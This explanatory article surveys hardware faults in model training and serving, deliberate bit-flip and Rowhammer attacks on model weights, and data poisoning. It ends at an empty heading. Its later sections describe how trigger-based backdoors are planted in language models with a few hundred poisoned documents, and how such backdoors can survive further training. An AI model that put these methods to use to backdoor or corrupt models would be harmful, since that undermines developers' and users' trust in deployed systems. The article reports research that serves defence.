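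Meta attributed only six interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google estimated a similar rate for its Gemini models, one event every week or two. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures.

In *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta reports on training its Muse Wonder models on Prometheus, a much larger cluster. There was one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, and later one per 54,000. The Llama 3 figures work out at about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, so the rate per chip has hardly changed, if Meta counted interruptions in the same way. But at one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, a job using 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes.

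New hardware can be much less reliable at first. Meta's Prometheus cluster initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, and Meta cut this to about 11, according to the Russian news site ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026). Eleven a day is one per 17,000 GPU-hours, while Lee and colleagues report one per 47,000, so the two figures probably cover different periods or kinds of interruption. Meta also cut the rate of training failures on its newer AMD chips to less than half its peak. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent data corruption among the problems that Meta's engineers had to solve to do so.

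These figures mostly describe faults that stopped a job. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 GPUs that had silently corrupted data in a large production cluster. Operators usually look for such GPUs by running short test programs and comparing the results with known answers. In the experience of the research team, most of whom work at ByteDance, these tests miss over 60% of defective devices.

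### What a faulty machine does to a language model

Ma and colleagues, from Harvard and Amazon, obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Their compiler fixed the order of every calculation, so any two healthy machines produced exactly the same numbers. Any difference between the machines in a pair therefore came from the fault.

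They first compared the results of individual parts of the network, overwriting each wrong result before it could affect the next part. The worst machine got about 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of calculation, while three machines made no errors in this test. The errors often came in bursts. Some wrong values were more than a hundred times too large, but over a whole training step, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the true gradient's length.

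The researchers then let the errors accumulate. During training from scratch, the loss on every faulty machine stayed nearly the same as on the healthy one, although the weights drifted apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, after which its weights quickly diverged from the healthy machine's. The models drifted at similar speeds even though some machines made far more errors than others. Apparently, the errors only put training on a different path, and the shape of the loss determined how fast the paths separated.

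Even when faults change the course of training, the resulting model is often just as good. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, CosmosQA, the healthy machine's model reached 90.8% accuracy, and most faulty machines produced models within a percentage point of that. These models gave different answers from the healthy machine's model no more often than did a model trained on the same data in a different order.

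After fine-tuning on one faulty machine, however, Mistral 7B's accuracy on CosmosQA fell from 56.3% to 0%. The loss had jumped near the end of training, leaving no time to recover. On another set of questions, the same machine produced a model slightly better than the healthy machine's, so a test on one task would not have shown whether the machine was safe to use.

The experiment probably understates how often these machines fail, because the comparisons slowed them down and some faults appear only under heavy load. On the other hand, each model was trained entirely on a faulty machine, whereas in a large run thousands of healthy machines would dilute a small error from one of them. The exception is a "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer uses for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one NaN spreads to all the machines when they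 average their gradients.

### Injecting faults

Naturally faulty chips are rare, so engineers usually test robustness by creating faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. It is the hardware counterpart of ImageNet-C, and its results also depend on which disturbances are chosen. Each test has to specify what goes wrong, how often, and which outcome counts as a failure.

The simplest test flips each bit of the stored weights independently with a small probability p, measures accuracy, and repeats this with many random patterns. Suppose a network has 10 million bfloat16 weights and p is 10⁻⁸. An average trial then has 1.6 flips, and about 9.5% of trials include a flip in a top exponent bit. If such a flip reduces accuracy from 95% to 10% and other flips do nothing, average accuracy is 87%. Each trial gives either 95% or 10%, so a tester should report the spread of results as well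 as the average.

Other tests inject faults while a program runs. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) does this to language models at the level of single instructions. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at NVIDIA, simulated one of the company's data-centre GPUs at the level of logic gates. They forced one connection at a time to stay at 0 or 1, as a permanent defect might. They ran 63 small programs, mainly additions and multiplications, using more than three million hours of simulator time.

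The outcomes fell into four groups. A fault was benign if the output was still correct, a hang if the program took more than twice its normal time, a detected error if the chip raised an alarm, and silent corruption if the program finished without an alarm but its output was wrong. Silent corruption happened about 25,000 times, compared with 28,000 hangs and detected errors.

The wrong values differed considerably from the random bit flips in the simplest test. About half were zeros, often because the fault had stopped a calculation from running. Only 1.01% were infinity or NaN, the values that software checks catch most easily. Fewer than 40% of the remaining errors had exactly one flipped bit, and flips were least common in the exponent. The errors also tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, because the GPU sends many calculations through the same faulty circuit.

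Compared with a defective processor, a test that flips bits uniformly and independently produces too many extremely large values and too few blocks of zeros. It is a better model of radiation striking unprotected memory. Tung and colleagues recommend drawing injected errors from the patterns they measured. They studied only permanent faults in one GPU design, so their percentages may not apply to other chips.

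### How error-correcting memory works

The main protection for stored bits is an error-correcting code (ECC), which adds check bits to the data. A small example stores four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even in one group of positions:

- The first group is 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- The second group is 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- The fourth position's group is 4, 5, 6 and 7.

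To store the data 1011, the memory writes 0110011. Suppose the bit in position 6 flips, giving 0110001. The group for check bit 1 still has an even number of 1s, but the groups for check bits 2 and 4 do not. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the error, and the memory flips that bit back.

If positions 3 and 6 both flip, the groups belonging to check bits 1 and 4 fail. The memory would respond by flipping position 5, which adds a third error. An eighth bit prevents this by making the total number of 1s even. One flip makes the total odd, but two leave it even. If a group fails while the total is even, at least two bits are wrong, so the memory reports an error instead of changing a bit. Three flips make the total odd again, so the memory may treat them as a single flip and silently store the wrong data.

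Error-correcting memory commonly uses eight check bits for every 64 data bits, an overhead of 12.5%. The check bits do not protect against arithmetic errors, so if a processor computes 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0, the memory stores the 0 without detecting an error.

### Checking the arithmetic

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A simple checksum can test the result. Take this product:

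[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

Semicolons separate the rows. The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this row of sums by the second matrix gives 62 and 72, which are also the column sums of the correct product. If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the second column adds up to 80, which is 8 too high. In a similar check on the rows, the second row is also 8 too high. The wrong number is therefore where the second row and second column meet, and subtracting 8 corrects it.

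The method works because the checksum is linear, the property that let attackers forge messages protected by a CRC. Checking the columns of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices adds less than 0.1% to the number of arithmetic operations, although moving the extra data also takes time.

Rounding makes checksums less reliable. A computer rounds after almost every operation, so the two sums being compared rarely agree exactly, even on a healthy chip. A tolerance strict enough to catch small errors also causes false alarms. Ma and colleagues tried such checksums on their faulty machines and could not detect the corruption reliably.

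Another defence that needs little computation is to limit the range of the weights. If no weight in a layer was larger than 0.3 after training, the system can reset anything larger to 0.3 or to zero. Of the sixteen possible bit flips in the weight of 0.0078125, this catches only the one that produces 2.7 × 10³⁶, which matters most. Engineers similarly limit the size of gradients during training. Meta does this to stop some NaNs from spreading, but warns that it can introduce partial errors.

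### Doing the work twice

The most dependable check is to repeat a calculation on another device, since a defective chip may produce the same error twice. Comparing two results reveals an error, and a third allows a majority vote, but this doubles or triples the cost. Few companies would pay that for a training run that already uses thousands of GPUs.

Ma and colleagues suggest checking a sample instead. In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. One extra group could repeat one group's work at each step, switching groups each time, and compare gradients. With 100 groups this would add about 1% to the computation, but a faulty group might go unchecked for 100 steps or more. Google used a related method for Gemini, running checks on spare machines.

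*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that recomputes the latest training step only when it detects signs of a harmful update. The method limited the damage from injected faults in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. It cannot catch the slow drift that Ma and colleagues saw unless the drift produces a visible sign.

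Companies also test machines between jobs. Meta's Fleetscanner program tests the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. A second program, Ripple, runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. The high miss rate at ByteDance suggests that such tests need to be combined with checks on the real workload.

### Checkpoints and spare chips

When a job fails, it restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights and the other data needed to continue. Vashishtha estimates that a job that fails every three hours and saves every 30 minutes loses about a sixth of its time. Each failure wastes 15 minutes of work on average, and finding the fault and restarting takes perhaps another 15.

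Saving more often wastes less work but takes time itself. If each save pauses the job for c minutes, the job saves every s minutes, and failures come every M minutes, the share of time lost to saving and repeated work is about

c/s + s/(2M)

The share of time lost to saving and to redoing work after failures is smallest when the interval between saves is s = √(2cM), where c is the time each save takes and M is the average time between failures. If each save takes one minute and a failure occurs every three hours on average, the best interval is 19 minutes and the loss is about 10.5%, not counting the time to find faults and restart.

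Checkpoints help less with silent corruption, because the saved copy may already contain the error. Meta also warns that a restarted job will fail again if it still uses the faulty chip. To isolate the chip, engineers may have to divide the cluster repeatedly and rerun short training jobs, a method that works only if the fault recurs.

Spare chips shorten the interruption when a GPU fails. Meta arranges the GPUs in its Prometheus cluster in groups of 72 and keeps eight in each group (11%) idle as replacements. With these spares and other measures, more than 85% of the cluster's time in the first stage of training went into useful work. Netflix combines automatic health checks and repairs with training software that can continue after a failure, according to InfoQ's *Netflix Treats GPU Reliability as a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026).

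### The degraded Claude answers of 2025

Faults can also affect a deployed model. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model. These were software and configuration errors, not broken chips, but they had much the same effect as silent corruption because the servers kept answering and some of the answers were wrong.

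The first fault began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on August 29 sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and the fault affected 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Later requests from the same user tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

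The other two faults affected how the model chose its words. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, after computing a probability for every possible next token. A configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so some people who asked questions in English received answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle.

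The third fault came from a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. For certain combinations of settings, the compiled version returned completely wrong results. Part of the problem was that some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the token calculated as most probable could differ between steps. The fault could appear or vanish when engineers changed an unrelated operation or switched on debugging tools. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

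Anthropic's usual tests did not catch the problem. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token does not always make the final answer wrong. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

A small fault is also hard to detect from an average score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and a fault affects 0.8% of requests and halves accuracy on those. The expected score falls by about 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. A larger test would help only if it ran on the same servers with the same settings as users' requests. Anthropic said it would make its tests more sensitive and run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

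## Deliberate bit flips in a model's memory

An attacker who can choose which bits to flip can ruin a network with about a dozen flips, even if a hundred random flips would barely affect it.

### Thirteen chosen flips and a hundred random ones

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) were the first to search a network with 8-bit weights for the bits that do the most damage when flipped. Their search uses the gradient, as projected gradient descent does, but changes stored bits instead of pixels.

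ResNet-18 stores its weights in about 93 million bits. Flipping 13 chosen bits lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among a thousand classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. The larger ResNet-50, with 204 million bits, needed only 11 chosen flips for a similar drop.

An attacker who alters pixels can choose a different change for each image, which can push accuracy below random guessing, to 0%. Bit flips change the weights in the same way for every image, so Rakin and colleagues counted an attack as complete once accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

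Choosing which bits to flip gives an attacker much less advantage over random flips when a network's weights are stored in floating point, because only floating-point weights can become enormous. When Rakin and colleagues stored ResNet-18 this way, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight ruined the network. In a 32-bit format, one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, so 100 random flips would hit at least one about 96% of the time.

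A single chosen bit flip can make a language model fail. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) tested seven models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights. They allowed only flips that kept a weight within the normal range for its layer, so a defence that resets oversized weights would not catch them. With bfloat16 weights, one flip reduced every model's score to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, had scored 77% before the flip. Guessing would give 25%, so the damaged models had presumably stopped producing answers in a form the test accepts.

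When the attack could change only 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test. The other three needed three to seven flips. These are the best results from three searches, each scored on 100 questions. Guo and colleagues did not measure how many random flips the same models tolerate.

The attack by Guo and colleagues reduced Qwen-1.8B's score on a test of telling positive reviews from negative ones to 0% by flipping one bit. An earlier attack, which flipped only the signs of weights, had made language models look much safer, because the same model still scored 94% after 500 flips.

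### Rowhammer

These experiments used software to flip the bits. To do the same to someone else's model, an attacker needs a way to flip bits in memory that they don't have permission to write to.

Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Accessing one row repeatedly in quick succession makes charge leak faster from nearby rows. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer, and researchers have studied it in computers' main memory since 2014.

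Rowhammer lets an attacker flip only some of the bits in memory. As *DeepHammer* (2020) explains, the memory must have a cell at the right position that flips in the right direction, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. An attacker who knows the 13 most damaging bits still can't flip them if they are stored in cells that Rowhammer doesn't affect.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer flips on a discrete graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with error correction (ECC) switched off. They found only eight flips in the four memory banks they tested. But flipping the top exponent bit of one 16-bit weight lowered accuracy to below 1% in each of five ImageNet classifiers, in one case from about 80% to 0.1%.

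ECC would have corrected all eight flips, since each was the only error in its block of memory. Lin and colleagues recommended turning it on, although it can slow the card by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of its memory. Nvidia agreed, and its July 2025 security notice cited the team's finding that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

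### GPUThor

In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues at the same university showed in *GPUThor* that ECC was not enough. They tested four Nvidia workstation cards and found thousands of times more flips than GPUHammer had. The table also includes GDDRHammer, the strongest earlier attack on a graphics card. All the figures are for cards with ECC switched off.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
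|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

There were so many flips that some fell in the same 16-byte block. Across the four cards, the team found 387 cases of two flips in one block, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two cases of three flips, which ECC can't reliably detect.

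They then repeated the attack on the A6000 with ECC switched on. They attacked four banks for about a day each, causing 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent error. An uncorrectable error stops every job on the card until someone resets the card. The silent error came from three flips in one block, which the ECC treated as a single flip and made worse by changing a fourth bit.

Even the detected errors were dangerous, because programs on the card could keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues corrupted the tables that control which memory a program may use and gained full control of the host computer. They did not damage a model, but an attacker with that much control could rewrite a model's weights directly, without needing a weak memory cell under each one.

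The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that this takeover works on all four cards with ECC on, but the team demonstrated it only on the A6000. They had rented the other three from a cloud provider that doesn't let customers turn ECC on. The A5000 had the most double flips, so it would probably do worse than the A6000, and the team estimated one uncorrectable error every 20 minutes.

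ECC still made the attack much slower. A takeover of the A6000 took about a minute from start to finish without ECC, but just finding errors that the attack could use took about four days when ECC was on.

### Why the error correction failed

In the common textbook design, 64 data bits and eight check bits form a 72-bit word. Suppose that each bit flips independently with probability 10⁻¹⁰ before the memory next checks the word. A word contains 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 pairs of bits, so

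P(two flips) ≈ 2,556 × (10⁻¹⁰)² ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷

The probability of a single flip is about 7.2 × 10⁻⁹. Only about one damaged word in 280 million would then have a second flip, so correcting single flips would protect the memory almost perfectly.

Squaring the probability is valid only if the two flips are independent. Suppose that whenever one bit in a word flips, there is a 1% chance that another flips too. The probability of a double flip is then 7.2 × 10⁻¹¹, almost three million times higher than if the flips were independent, although single flips are about as rare as before.

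Rowhammer flips share a common cause, because the attack weakens many cells in one area at the same time. On the A5000, Lin and colleagues found an average of 23,597 flips per bank. A bank holds about 537 million bits, so the rate was about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ per bit. At this rate, the probability of two flips in a 72-bit word would be about 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is 190 billion times the estimate for accidental flips.

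Within the attacked bank, the flips were only slightly more clustered than chance would predict. Independent flips at the measured rate would produce about 66 double flips per bank in 16-byte blocks, and the team found an average of 76.5. The attack could produce these double flips by concentrating a very large number of flips in a small part of the memory, without aiming two at the same block. Accidental faults spread over the whole machine would almost never be that concentrated.

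### What an attacker needs, and which cards withstood the attack

The attacker has to run a program on the same graphics card as the model, but the program doesn't need special privileges. According to The Hacker News, it could belong to another customer sharing the card, or be untrusted code on a single-user machine. Someone who can only send questions to a chatbot doesn't have this access. To choose the most damaging weights, the attacker also needs a copy of the model, which anyone can download if its developer has published the weights.

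The GPUThor team found no flips on several other cards, including the RTX 4090, L4, L40 and A30. The A30 uses HBM, a type of stacked memory common in data-centre cards. The GPUHammer team had also found no flips on the A100, another HBM card. They expected the H100 and RTX 5090 to be safe for now because their memory chips have built-in error correction, which would probably hide single flips.

The cards that showed no flips may need a different attack. The GPUThor team tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of them, and suggested that some may have different built-in defences against Rowhammer. A low count can also be misleading. The number of flips that researchers could cause in four of the A6000's memory banks rose from 8 to 57,247 in a little over a year.

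Nvidia now advises customers to use ECC together with a feature that limits which parts of the computer's main memory the card can reach. It also recommends watching error counts and restricting untrusted programs. The researchers add that customers who don't trust each other should not share a card. They think a full solution needs stronger error correction or better Rowhammer defences in the hardware.

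### Training a network to survive flipped bits

A network can also learn to tolerate damaged weights. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues trained networks to tolerate both random and deliberately chosen bit flips. They wanted to save energy by running memory at a low voltage, which causes random flips, and to protect the networks against attackers.

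They first chose a way of storing 8-bit weights that limits the harm from each flip, then kept every weight within a narrow range during training. Small weights can produce a confident answer only if many of them contribute, so the network depends less on any one of them. Training a network to be less confident raised its error rate from 13.1% to 29.4% when 1% of its bits were flipped, which supports this explanation.

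Finally, they added bit flips to training. At each step, they computed one gradient with the intact weights and another with a copy containing random flips, and used both to update the network. For adversarial training, they replaced the random flips with up to 160 flips found by a gradient search.

On CIFAR-10, a network with only the improved storage format had an error rate of 4.3% with no flips and 32.1% when 1% of its bits flipped at random. Limiting the weights in each layer reduced the error rate with flips to 7.0%, and training on random flips reduced it to 6.4%. ECC could not correct this many flips, since about 13.5% of 64-bit words would contain at least two.

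The random flips had to be different each time during training. A network trained with one fixed pattern of flips, affecting 2.5% of its bits, had an error rate of 7.4% on that pattern but 61.6% on random patterns with the same number of flips. Networks trained on varied random flips also tolerated errors measured on two real memory chips, even though the errors on one chip tended to line up in columns. But training on flipped weights didn't make networks more robust to flipped bits in the input images.

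A search for the worst flips did far more damage than chance. The CIFAR-10 network has about 44 million bits, so flipping 1% of them at random means about 440,000 flips. With only the improved storage format, 320 chosen flips raised the error rate to 91%, about the same as guessing. The table gives the highest error rate that the attacks of Stutz and colleagues reached for each network:

| Training | No flips | 160 chosen flips | 320 | 640 |
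|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved storage only | 4.9% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Limited weights | 5.3% | 20.5% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| Limited weights, random flips | 5.4% | 14.7% | 33.9% | 80.4% |
| Limited weights, chosen flips | 5.5% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 77.4% |

Training on random bit flips protected the network against flips chosen by an attacker almost as well as adversarial training did, and slightly better at 160 flips. For images, by contrast, training on noise gives almost no protection against an attacker with the usual budget. Stutz and colleagues point out that their random training flipped about 880,000 bits at a time, thousands of times more than the attacker could. This difference in size can't be the whole explanation, because image networks also train on noise far larger than the attacks that fool them. The limit on the weights probably matters too, since it accounts for most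 of the improvement at 160 flips.

Rakin and colleagues found that adversarial training didn't help against their attack, but they trained with only one flipped bit per batch and didn't limit the weights.

The protection has limits. A stronger search can find more damaging flips. With 320 flips, the 2019 attack raised the error rate of the network with limited weights to 25%, while the newer attack raised it to 61%. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of images with 200 classes, every network that Stutz and colleagues tested had an error rate above 96% after 240 chosen flips.

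## Mislabelled and poisoned training data

An attacker who can't reach a model's memory may still be able to add to its training data. Bad training data also arises by accident, for example when people mislabel pictures or a program saves a garbled web page. In the 1980s, learning theorists calculated that a learner can tolerate far more random labelling errors than malicious errors.

### Random flips and chosen examples

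*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies a learner that picks one rule from a finite list. In its example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers. Each traveller's label is wrong with probability η (eta), independently of the others, perhaps because a search missed the contraband.

The learner chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees only with wrong labels, so its disagreement rate is η. If another rule is wrong about a share d of travellers, its rate is

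d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

As long as η is below one half, this rate is higher than η, so with enough examples the learner can reject every bad rule. At one half, the labels are random and contain no information.

Learning requires many more examples as the share of wrong labels approaches half. If 40% of labels are wrong, a rule with a 5% error rate disagrees with 41% of the labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 40%. For 1,000 candidate rules and a 1% risk of failure, Angluin and Laird's formula gives a sample size of about 244,000, compared with 230 when every label is right. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take an impractical amount of computation.

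In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li considered an attacker who controls a share of the examples and chooses both their content and labels. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once that share reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

Their proof constructs two rules that produce identical data once the attacker has added examples. In a simplified version, 5% of road signs are of a rare type, and the learner must learn whether it means "stop" or "give way". If it means "stop", 50 of 1,000 correctly labelled examples show the rare sign with that label. The attacker adds 50 more labelled "give way", which make up 4.8% of the resulting 1,050 examples. If the sign meant "give way", an attacker could add 50 "stop" labels and the learner would receive exactly the same data. The learner can only guess, and a wrong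 guess mislabels 5% of all signs. More data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same.

Random flips at a rate of 4.8% would change only two or three of the 50 correct labels on the rare sign. Even at a rate of 40%, about 30 of the 50 would still be correct. The attacker does more harm by putting every wrong label where there are few correct ones.

Kearns and Li had hardware errors in mind as well as attackers. They argued that such errors may be rare but can mangle data so unpredictably that a worst-case model is safer. They showed that tolerance of random flips can depend on seeing examples with both labels. If the customs official sees only travellers labelled "smuggler" and doesn't know the exact error rate, the limit of ε/(1 + ε) applies even to random flips, because the innocent travellers who get that label might all be of one type, which would look like another type of smuggler.

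### An average of 100 readings

The same difference appears in an average. Suppose a thermometer takes 100 readings in a room at 20 degrees, with normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree. In one case, an electrical disturbance adds random errors with a standard deviation of 10 degrees to five readings. In another, an attacker changes each of the five lowest readings to 1,000 degrees.

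| | Typical error of the mean | Typical error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| No bad readings | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Five random errors | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Five readings chosen by an attacker | 49 | 0.18 |

The attacker can move the mean as far as they like. The median, or middle value, rises by only about 0.13 degrees, to where the 55th and 56th readings used to be, and it would rise no further if the attacker wrote a million instead of 1,000.

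A simple filter would discard a reading of 1,000 degrees, but the attacker could instead add 2.5 degrees to five ordinary readings. This would raise the mean by 0.125 degrees. Five errors of the same size with random signs would typically move it by only 0.056 degrees, because they partly cancel.

Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, shows that when an attacker controls a share β of n normally distributed readings, the median's error is at most proportional to 1/√n + β. More readings shrink the 1/√n term but not the β term, and no other method does better by more than a constant factor. The result holds even if the attacker inspects all the data before choosing which readings to replace. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, call this "nasty" noise, and use "malicious" noise for an attacker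 who corrupts a random subset.

Machine learning often involves averaging data points that are each a long list of numbers. Taking the median at each position separately works less well when the lists are long, because an attacker can shift every median slightly. The total error can then grow with the square root of the list's length, which is a factor of 100 for 10,000 numbers. The Tukey median avoids this growth but is NP-hard to compute. In 2016, researchers found a fast method whose error from corrupted data does not grow with the length of the list. It works because a small share of bad points can't move the mean far in any direction without also increasing the spread in that direction.

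For corrupted training data, protection against attackers carries over to accidents. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) proves that any deterministic method that withstands an attacker also copes with random data in which extreme values are common.

### How much label noise networks tolerate

Neural networks can learn even when most of their training labels are wrong, if the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled handwritten digit. About 11 of every 101 labels were then correct, compared with about 10 if all had been random, but a network still reached over 90% accuracy on correctly labelled test digits. On CIFAR-10, a network reached 85% with ten randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one.

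The random labels push the weights in different directions, so their effects roughly cancel, while the correct labels push them in a similar direction. The network needs more correct labels as the proportion of random ones rises. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and 10,000 when there were 50.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) generalised the two-class limit of one half to more classes. If wrong labels are spread evenly over K classes, a suitable network with unlimited data can learn the best possible classifier as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and in the most extreme test by Rolnick and colleagues about 89% of the labels were wrong.

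Real mistakes are less evenly spread, since people are more likely to label a husky "wolf" than "teapot". If all the wrong labels for each class are the same other class, the limit drops back to one half. In both cases, the correct label must remain the most common one for pictures of that kind.

Language models also tolerate a good deal of random error. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers rewarded models for matching an answer key in which some correct answers had been replaced with each model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the key wrong, most results stayed close to those with a clean key. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that noisy rewards mainly slow learning, provided they still carry some information.

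In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with random gibberish. When gibberish made up 20% of the data, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.3%, compared with 71.2% for a model trained without gibberish.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

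Gibberish is much more dangerous when an attacker ties it to a trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to plant a backdoor, so that the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

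The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The team also fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

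These tiny shares are consistent with the limit of Kearns and Li, because that limit concerns the average error on naturally occurring inputs, which almost never contain the trigger.

Producing gibberish is a fairly harmless failure. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More clean training slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a more harmful backdoor can survive such training, and that it succeeded more often in larger models.

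### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training data also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The classifier learned to label patched pictures of 0 to 4 as "7", but gave that label to only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. After the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4, that figure rose to 60.5%.

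In the original data, either the patch or the digit's shape could explain the label "7" on a patched 3. Clean 3s rule out the shape, so the classifier learns to associate the label with the patch and gives that label to other patched digits. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the effect requires clean data that contrasts with the poison.

The team found the same effect in language models. They told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but training on such data can pass traits to a copy of the same model. A copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

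They suggest a simple formula for the share L of the trait that the copy shows when it meets the trigger:

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c) )

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely they match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. Unrelated clean data has a q of 0 and does not affect L. In the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions also reduced the rate of German answers to 0%.

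The formula doesn't explain why a large amount of poison can work alone, as 50,000 lists did for one model. The language-model experiments also used only two small, fine-tuned models. Even so, the results show that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself may wrongly conclude it is harmless.

Clean data can weaken a backdoor if it includes the trigger. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), researchers paired some clean responses with the prompt that triggered an unwanted behaviour, and the behaviour became less common in every setup. To use this method against an attacker, a developer would first have to discover the trigger.

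### Defences against mistakes and against poison

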